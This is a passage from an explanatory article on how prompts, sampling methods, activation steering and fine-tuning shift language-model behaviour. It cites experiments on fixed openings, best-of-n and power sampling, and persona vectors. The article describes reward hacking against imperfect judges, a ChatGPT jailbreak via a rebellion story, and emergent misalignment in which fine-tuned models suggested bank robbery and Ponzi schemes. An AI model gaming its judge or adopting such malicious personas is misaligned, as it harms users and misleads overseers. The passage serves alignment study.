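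The fixed opening also lengthened Olmo's responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the extra length does not seem to explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses twice as long again and scored below the unaided model. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, the chosen opening was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. An arbitrary opening is not enough, since ten random ones scored between 27% and 47%. An automatic prompt optimiser with access to the correct answers selected "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which makes more sense as an instruction but scored only 67%.

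Reinforcement learning also favoured the same openings. Wang and colleagues trained both models for 300 steps, rewarding only correct answers and using no KL penalty. The probability of the chosen opening rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the models before and after training differed mainly in their predictions for the first two tokens.

In another experiment, one Olmo model wrote the opening and the other continued it. The base model scored 78% when it continued openings from the trained model. The trained model scored 44% when it continued openings from the base model, barely above the 42% the base model scored on its own. Training had mostly changed how the model begins, p(c|x), and had done little to change how it continues, p(y|x,c). This is relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, though these were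 short runs on mathematics.

The effect of training also depended on the wording of the prompt. The version of Olmo in the table, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 75% to 53% on MATH-500 when the question came in a different format. Fixing the opening words raised its score to 78%.

### Turning "Chicken" into a cue for reasoning

The word "Okay" contains no mathematical guidance, but it begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other models) in Olmo's midtraining data. To test whether this association caused the effect, Wang and colleagues reran midtraining from the end of Olmo's main pretraining, using 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the usual amount. They then repeated this run with edited text, keeping the data order and random seed the same.

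One edited version had "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout. Another had the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The scores are percentages on MATH-500 and are lower than before because the training was shorter.

| Midtraining data | No fixed opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
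| The same, with "Okay" marking questions | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

After the original training, answers beginning with "Chicken" tended to go wrong immediately. When asked to factor an algebraic expression, the model instead made up a problem about boxes of chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it solved the given problem and still used the word elsewhere to mean a bird or food. When "Okay" marked questions in the training data, the model wrote a new question after that opening.

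After the first edit, the model still reasoned well whenever someone else supplied the word "Okay", probably because it had already learned to associate the two in pretraining. But the edit clearly suppressed the model's own use of the word, whose probability after the blank line fell from 15% to about one in two million.

As a side effect, the edits also raised scores without a fixed opening from 13.8% to 23.3% and 26.7%. The edited models more often started straight on a solution, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the rise. This rise is too small to explain why scores with the opening "Chicken" went from 2.4% to 37.2%, and it cannot explain why scores with "Okay" fell sharply.

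Instructions can also work by association. A model that seems to obey an instruction may partly be recalling the text that usually surrounds it. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" in the midtraining data with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. This raised accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%. The model trained on the edited data scored 15% with "Think step by step".

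The "Chicken" result persisted when all 100 billion midtraining tokens were edited. Accuracy after that opening reached 77%, compared with 18% without the edit. The effect was weaker in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another developer, where accuracy rose from 1% to 12% when reasoning traces made up about 0.6% of the tokens.

Still, most of the evidence comes from two models and from mathematics. None of the openings tried with Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, helped much. Olmo and SmolLM3 both learned from many synthetic traces that begin the same way, which may make their openings unusually effective. The gains were also smaller in fully post-trained models. The instruction-tuned Olmo went from 92% to 94%, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B gained about six points with its thinking mode off and none with it on.

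In a smaller test on safety, slight differences in the opening words greatly changed how often Olmo's base model gave harmful responses. Without a fixed opening, it did so for 27% of unsafe requests. The blank line and "Okay" cut this to 0.2%, but a space, "Okay" and a comma raised it to 42%. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse 99% of the unsafe requests, but also 89% of harmless ones.

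### The Waluigi effect

If an answer's first words have this much influence, a bad turn later in a conversation might be hard to undo. Xiao thinks so because online discussions often go from polite to toxic and seldom become polite again. The essay calls such parts of the data "absorbing states", which a prompt can hardly get the model out of.

The Waluigi effect is the claim, from Nardo's post, that training a model to have some trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. It is named after Waluigi, Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo gives several reasons. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum banner forbidding a topic is evidence that the topic will come up. Specifying a character takes a lot of information, but reversing its values then takes very little more. And stories that introduce a hero usually introduce an opposite.

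*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates this from a stronger claim in Nardo's post, the "collapse conjecture", which holds that models fall into the bad character and stay there. Polite replies from a chatbot fit both a sincerely polite character and a hostile one pretending to be polite, so they can never rule out the hostile one. A single hostile reply, however, rules out the sincere character. Nardo concluded that any sufficiently long conversation would end with the hostile character.

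As evidence, Nardo cited conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become friendly again. People publish such conversations because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Nardo also got ChatGPT to break its rules by giving it a part in a story about rebellion. This shows that a user can get the model to play a bad character, but not that the model would stay in that character.

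In comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, readers identified a mathematical flaw in the argument that collapse is inevitable. Suppose the sincere character is always polite, the pretender is polite half the time, and the two start out equally likely. Each polite reply then doubles the odds that the character is sincere. After ten polite replies, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the next reply is hostile is 1 in 2,050. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a hostile reply is only 50%, the same as the initial chance that the character is the pretender. Nardo conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable".

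Other readers tried to defend the argument by pointing out that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so early polite replies eventually drop out and the probability of a pretender stops falling. If the model can take in only the last ten replies, a hostile one will eventually appear, after about 2,050 replies on average. But hostile replies drop out too. The pretender will eventually produce ten polite replies in a row, after another 2,046 on average, and the odds against a pretender will then return to 1,024 to 1.

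Any lasting asymmetry therefore has to come from the training data, as in Xiao's version of the argument. It is not obvious that the data are so lopsided. One commenter noted that villains in fiction often repent or turn out to have been on the right side all along.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can struggle to recover from a bad start, at least in mathematics. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer gave 69% to 71% accuracy. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth gave only 23% to 30%, below the model's 38% without it. The trained model also failed to recover from the base model's openings. But good openings were just as persistent, so the effect is not limited to bad behaviour.

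Some evidence from conversations goes against the conjecture. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an evaluation in which models drifted into what the evaluators called a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. The evaluators had assigned the models harmful tasks in some of the interactions. They had seen no other comparable state, hostile or otherwise.

Training data have also changed since 2023. One reader of Nardo's post predicted that the problem would mostly disappear once models had been trained on enough conversations in which a helpful assistant stays helpful or corrects small lapses. Base models such as Olmo are now trained on many examples of assistant behaviour during midtraining, so they no longer have to learn how a polite assistant behaves only from novels and forum threads.

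## Changing the sampling or the activations

Developers can change what users see without changing the prompt or the weights. They can change how a program samples answers from the model, or alter the network's activations while it generates text.

### Best-of-n and its judge

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them and shows the user only the best. In the cleaners example, a perfect judge picks a good answer whenever at least one of the n answers is good. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 28% for 16 answers and 87% for 100. About 39 answers are needed to match the 55% share of good answers from tilting the base model with β at 0.25. Harmful answers become rare at a much smaller n, because the user sees one only when all n answers are harmful. With four answers, that happens about 4 times in 100,000.

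To see how far this moves the output from the base model, suppose that no two answers get the same score and that each one is individually very unlikely. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹ where the base model's is 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n,

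KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers often treated this as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when some answers are common or many have the same score. If each kind of answer about cleaners counts as one outcome, the bound is 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.62 for 100, while the divergences are 0.57 and 3.02. In a small example, Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n and exponential tilting can produce quite different distributions but win about equally often against the base model at the same divergence.

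The bound grows with the logarithm of n, but the computation required grows in proportion to n. The bathroom calculation has a prior of 10⁻¹², so it would take about 690 billion samples to have an even chance of seeing it once. Sampling until an answer passes a threshold uses computing power more efficiently. For the question about cleaners, this takes 50 attempts on average and always ends with a good answer, whereas best-of-50 succeeds only 64% of the time.

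Real judges make mistakes, and more samples give them more chances to do so. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful but so polished that the judge ranks it above everything else. The share of the judge's picks that are good then peaks at about 82% with around 150 samples and falls to 37% with 1,000, even though the judge's average score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern of falling true quality and rising scores.

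*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model is prone to reward hacking when n is large, and offers a more cautious selection rule whose performance does not fall as n grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure and use win rate instead. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking when judged by win rate, but they prove that a simple variant prevents it and performs optimally.

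### Low temperature and majority votes

Sharpening shifts probability towards outputs that are already likely under the model, without needing a judge. This is usually done by sampling at a low temperature. The temperature setting raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely token.

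Sharpening can make a model better than any of the people it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on chess games from Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to a set level. The models saw moves and results but no ratings. When sampled at a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

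The paper explains this as a majority vote. For example, three players might each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player. A model of all three would give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At temperature 1 it would play no better than they do, but near zero it would find the best move every time. The paper also proves that, if all the players contribute equally to every position, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 can never beat the best of them.

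The vote works only if players make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500, and the moves in its data were less varied. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They describe the effect as removing errors and present no evidence of new abstract reasoning. The chess result is a good example of amplification because the games are better than those in the data, yet the model already gave the highest probability to the moves it played.

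In the cleaners example, 90% of the answers are indifferent, so a vote between the three kinds would eliminate the good ones.

### Sampling from a power of the distribution

Temperature adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, regardless of what could follow. Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the first is *a*, only one second token can follow, and that answer has a probability of 44%. If the first is *b*, two can follow, and each of those answers has a probability of 28%. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens favours *b*, by 0.31 to 0.19. If we square the probabilities of whole answers instead, *a* is favoured by 0.19 to a combined 0.16 for the two answers starting with *b*, because *a* leads to the most likely answer.

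Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, therefore sharpen the distribution over whole answers:

p_α(y) = p₀(y)^α / Σ p₀(y′)^α, with α greater than 1

This is the tilting formula with log p₀(y) as the reward and β equal to 1/(α − 1). The reward depends only on how likely a text is, so the result depends on how the probability of each kind of answer is divided among individual texts. If each kind of answer about cleaners were a single text, an α of 4 would reduce good answers to about one in four million. But if one stock warning had a probability of 1.9% and no other text had more than 0.1%, the warning would make up over 99% of answers.

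Nobody can add up p₀(y)^α over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program writes up to 192 tokens, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

min( 1, [ p₀(y′)^α · q(y | y′) ] / [ p₀(y)^α · q(y′ | y) ] )

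where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. After ten such attempts the program adds the next block. It never looks at a correct answer or a reward.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with α at 4. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and the GRPO models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics only.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
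|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. However, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen gained on MATH-500. Power sampling's 60-point lead over reinforcement learning with Phi on HumanEval is misleading, because reinforcement learning had made Phi worse. Power sampling also kept more variety. It solved more of MATH-500 than the GRPO model when given several attempts per problem, and it matched the base model when given many.

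The method generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. That multiple is proportional to length, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would require about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later researchers have tried to reduce this overhead. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) rewrites only from positions where the model is uncertain, and *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidates at once and copies the promising ones.

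A later test was less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling to three newer models. It raised MATH-500 scores by only 2 to 4 points, well short of reinforcement learning, though their baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens somewhat. On the harder AIME problems they found no consistent gain, and one model fell from 20% to 17% on the 2024 set. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition from 7% to 13%. Power sampling favours probable text, and repetitive text is often very probable, which may explain the increase in repetition.

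### Guidance by contrast

Contrastive guidance compares two predictions and strengthens whatever distinguishes them. One prediction, p₊, leans towards what the developer wants. The other, p₋, is neutral or leans the other way. For each candidate token, the program computes

log p_new = (1 + w) · log p₊ − w · log p₋ + a constant

This multiplies p₊ by (p₊/p₋)^w, which is another exponential tilt. If we applied the formula to whole answers, contrasting the prompts with and without the earlier household safety heading would raise the share of good answers from 61% to over 99% when w is 1. Real programs apply the formula one token at a time, so the result would differ somewhat.

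The two predictions can come from different models or different prompts. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of sampling methods, describes DExperts, which uses an expert and an "anti-expert" model to reduce toxic language, and ROSE, which contrasts a prompt with a reversed one. Users of image generators do something similar when they enter a negative prompt such as "bad quality, deformed". According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), developers have not widely adopted that form of guidance for language models.

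Subtraction can also promote nonsense. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 50% under both predictions, while a stray token has a probability of 10⁻⁴ under p₊ and 10⁻⁹ under p₋. With w at 1, the stray token becomes 20 times as likely as the sensible one. The usual safeguard, described in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), is to discard every token whose probability under p₊ is below a fixed fraction of the top token's.

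The same formula can show what a training run added to a model. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) subtracts a base model's predictions from those of its fine-tuned version, which recovers facts the researchers had planted in the fine-tuning data.

Each contrast needs two predictions per token, and using two models takes more memory. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) reduces this overhead by applying the contrast only where the model is uncertain.

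### Persona vectors

Activation steering changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy.

To find one, researchers write pairs of prompts that call for the trait and for its opposite. The model answers both, a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour, and the researchers average the activations at one layer over each set of answers. The vector v is the difference between the two averages. A program can then add it to the activations h as the model writes:

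h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the vector's length, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. A positive c strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which these directions form. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from 17 versions of Olmo-3-7B saved at different stages of pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

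Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even sooner, but the method could not detect them in earlier versions of the model, which wrote too poorly. These early vectors also steered the fully post-trained model, though later ones generally had more effect. This is good evidence that post-training leaves the directions in place, as the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues would predict, but it does not establish that post-training works through them.

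The evil trait reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing, and the earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Post-training weakened the vectors' effects at different stages. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect, probably because the example answers are polite. The evil and sycophancy vectors' effects fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, reduced them only slightly further.

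The researchers found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model whose earliest available version had completed 1.4% of its pretraining. But humour was easier to strengthen in Apertus-8B, and evil vectors from versions trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

A trait has more than one direction. Vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories all worked, but the similarity between any two was below 0.5. The effects were modest. The vector from descriptions raised Olmo's average evil score by about 13 points out of 100, and the judge rated the coherence of the resulting text at 56 out of 100.

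### Prompts as evidence, steering as a changed prior

The household safety heading multiplied the odds of a safety page by 200. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompts supply evidence of this kind, whereas steering changes the starting odds. On a log scale the two effects add up:

log odds of the persona = b + a·m + g·Nᵈ

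Here b is the model's initial log odds, m is the strength of steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt that show the persona. The exponent d is less than 1, so each further example adds less evidence.

Suppose b is −6, a is 2, g is 1 and d is 0.5. Without steering, the probability of the persona is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Steering with a strength of 1 lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 36 to 16. Near 50%, a small change in the prompt or the steering can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, even though the log odds change smoothly.

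Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each prompt contained up to 128 examples of the persona agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, followed by a new statement for the model to respond to. The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour.

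This is an impressive fit for four parameters per persona, but it covers only yes-or-no answers, and the formula describes averages better than individual responses. It fails when steering is very strong, and steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. The results also cannot prove that steering changes a prior, because adding a fixed piece of evidence would shift the log odds by the same constant amount. The researchers describe the shift as a change in the prior because it does not depend on the prompt.

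### Side effects of steering

Adding a vector can damage abilities unrelated to the trait. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models up and down on seven behaviours, looking for the largest effect that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a limit. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 held up on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 held up.

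Other abilities still suffered at the three-point limit. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions, most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. Effects measured on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free writing. Steering could raise or lower sycophancy as intended, but steering against hallucination raised the hallucination score slightly, as did steering towards it.

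Steering one behaviour often changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models and found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested. The side effect can depend on which behaviour in a pair is steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two vectors is the same in both cases, so it can't reliably predict side effects. A method that estimates how a vector's influence spreads through later layers correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged.

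Prompting is often safer than steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires recalling facts about a particular person.

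## Fine-tuning on chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the answers developers want. This changes the weights, whereas developers have to supply a prompt or a steering vector again for every answer.

Each example, known as a demonstration, consists of a prompt and a good answer. A program joins the two into one text and computes the same loss as in pretraining. Developers mainly want better answers, so they can give the answer's tokens more weight than the prompt's. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, by Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI, used a weight of 1.0 for answers and 0.1 for prompts.

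### What a demonstration raises and lowers

At each position, the network computes a score for every possible next token. The probabilities are the exponentials of these scores, rescaled to sum to one. If the demonstration continues with token y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score z of token k is

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − 1 if k is y, and p_k otherwise

Each update raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave that token. An improbable demonstration therefore has a strong effect, and one that the model would have written anyway has almost none. The update lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

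In the question about cleaners, suppose the three kinds of answer are three tokens, each with its own score, and developers train on good answers only. Each update subtracts exactly the derivative from each score.

| Updates | Good | Indifferent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 74.2% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 35.3% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 26.4% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |

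The harmful share more than doubles at first and takes five updates to fall back below 8%. The updates push hardest against indifferent answers because these are the most common, and part of the probability removed from them goes to harmful answers. This is still prior amplification, because good answers become more likely relative to harmful ones at every step. But unlike the rewards in the earlier example, the demonstrations don't indicate that a harmful answer is worse than an indifferent one.

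In a real network the three scores would share weights, so the percentages would not follow this table exactly.

### Full and low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r) · B · A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows and α sets the scale. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With a rank r of 32, B and A together hold 320,000. With a rank of 1 they hold 10,000.

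Xiao writes in The Gradient that LoRA lets people fine-tune fairly large models on consumer hardware, but that full fine-tuning has more potential to change a model's behaviour. But small updates can also have wide effects. According to a summary by OpenAI researchers, Turner and colleagues made a model broadly harmful with a rank-1 update to a single matrix.

The number of trained weights is also a poor measure of how much information fine-tuning adds. Some researchers had compressed the change in weights to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign that the model had learned little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that even one bit per weight overstates what it learned. For a model with three billion weights, that comes to about 375 megabytes, while their largest fine-tuning dataset takes up about four megabytes. When they searched for the shortest program that reaches a given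 score, prompts were best at the smallest program sizes, compressed training examples at medium sizes, and LoRA weights only at the largest.

### Eighty examples, then a thousand

About two years before LIMA, Solaiman and Dennison tried to change how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive topics such as abuse, beauty and injustice. They wrote down the position they wanted on each of eight topics, then hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as science and government policy, and the other ten targeted topics the model had handled badly.

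After two passes through this small set, human raters found the models' answers closer to the intended positions, and an automatic classifier gave the answers lower toxicity scores. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, improved the most, and its results on most tests of general ability stayed within 1% of the original's. To test whether any well-written text would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These models were less toxic than the original but more toxic than the models trained on the chosen answers.

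Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the 80 fine-tuning examples. Solaiman and Dennison speculated that the models were extrapolating from similar text in GPT-3's pretraining data. This would be prior amplification, though they did not use the term or test the idea.

LIMA repeated the approach on a broader range of tasks. Zhou and colleagues wanted varied questions with answers in a uniform style. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose the stopping point for training manually, because how well the model predicted held-out answers was a poor guide to the quality of its writing.

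In experiments with a smaller model, variety and quality mattered more than quantity. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave results half a point better on a six-point scale than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Adding more examples of the same kind made little difference. Thirty sample dialogues greatly improved LIMA's longer conversations. Thirteen examples of how to handle toxic or malicious requests were less effective. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

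### What is left of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues called their proposal that post-training mainly teaches format the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, following a power law:

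P ∝ D^(1/b)

Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept decreasing as the training set grew to its full size of several thousand.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the GSM8K problems right, and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for the original evidence, because Zhou and colleagues relied on such comparisons.

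Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis needs to specify a target score. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo's 32-billion-weight model to 72% on GSM8K, when none of the base models they tested had scored above 30% unaided. Reaching 78% took a program the size of a photograph, and larger programs added little. On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues are right that a few examples don't bring out a model's best performance, but a very short program can bring out most of it.

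Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews work in which fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words and didn't change the representation of meaning. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports swapping the internal states for a passage of text between base and post-trained models. From the middle of the network onwards, the swap didn't change the model's judgement of the text, which is what the hypothesis would predict. But post-training had changed more than the output format. It had also altered weights in the early layers, which changed how the model used the text when processing the question and affected the quality of its judgement.

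The hypothesis therefore holds up well for tone and layout, but for skills it holds only up to a certain score. It is also little help in predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model better or worse at using its knowledge.

### Is success guaranteed?

Xiao writes that "if the data is good and the models are large, success is guaranteed." This is nearly true if success means imitating the demonstrations, because the loss measures imitation. Imitation can still fall short, as it did when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, though GPT-2 is a small model.

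With large models, the harder part is knowing which data are good. LIMA's examples were excellent by most standards but did little to improve the model's mathematics. Solaiman and Dennison's first attempt used sample answers written by one of the researchers, who was not a professional writer. The model's answers were no better than the samples and tended to be more biased. Even the final version replaced some biases with others. The word the largest model most often used to describe Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "heterosexual".

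A good demonstration for one model can be a bad one for another. In discussing human feedback, Xiao cites John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, as saying that a model should answer confidently if it knows the answer and hedge if it doesn't. A confident demonstration trains both models to sound confident, and the one that doesn't know the answer can only do so by guessing. This fits several studies reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning made it hallucinate more.

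### Each example as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model in February 2026 to explain why fine-tuning changes behavior that the examples don't show. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of the personas learned in pretraining, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. To predict the effect of a training example, developers should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example is expected to make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too.

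Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret. The developer could train it to reply either that it doesn't know what they are or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an Assistant more willing to lie. They also cite a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had that many.

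Bayes' rule shows how such evidence could add up. Suppose a base model assigns a 97% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 2% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, these characters insert a security flaw 1%, 30% and 60% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probabilities become about 45%, 28% and 28%. After ten, the probability of the malicious programmer is 99.8%. That character may also give malicious advice about money or health.

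These numbers are invented, and training does not follow the calculation exactly. If it did, ten bad examples would transform a model. Marks and colleagues call the idea that fine-tuning is simply conditioning "somewhat too strong".

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025 and later published it in Nature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

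According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material. The second control is more informative because it shows that the effect depends on the context of the flawed code as well as the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

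Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often so absurd that the model learned to be satirical.

In these tests, a training set could contain some bad examples without causing misalignment. With training sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. Misalignment also seemed easy to reverse. For a model trained on insecure code, 35 updates with four secure examples each reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and 35 updates on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

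The size of the effect varies widely between models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. In a later study, an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave coherent, misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time.

Even examples that look harmless can cause some misalignment, such as those expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or other unpopular tastes. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten updates on ordinary text written by people. It is therefore hard to tell whether data is good by reading one example at a time.

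### Villains and sarcasm inside the network

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. This second network describes each of GPT-4o's activations as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They trained it on pretraining data so that its features would reflect what GPT-4o had learned before post-training. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after GPT-4o was trained on bad answers, and steered the original model with each one.

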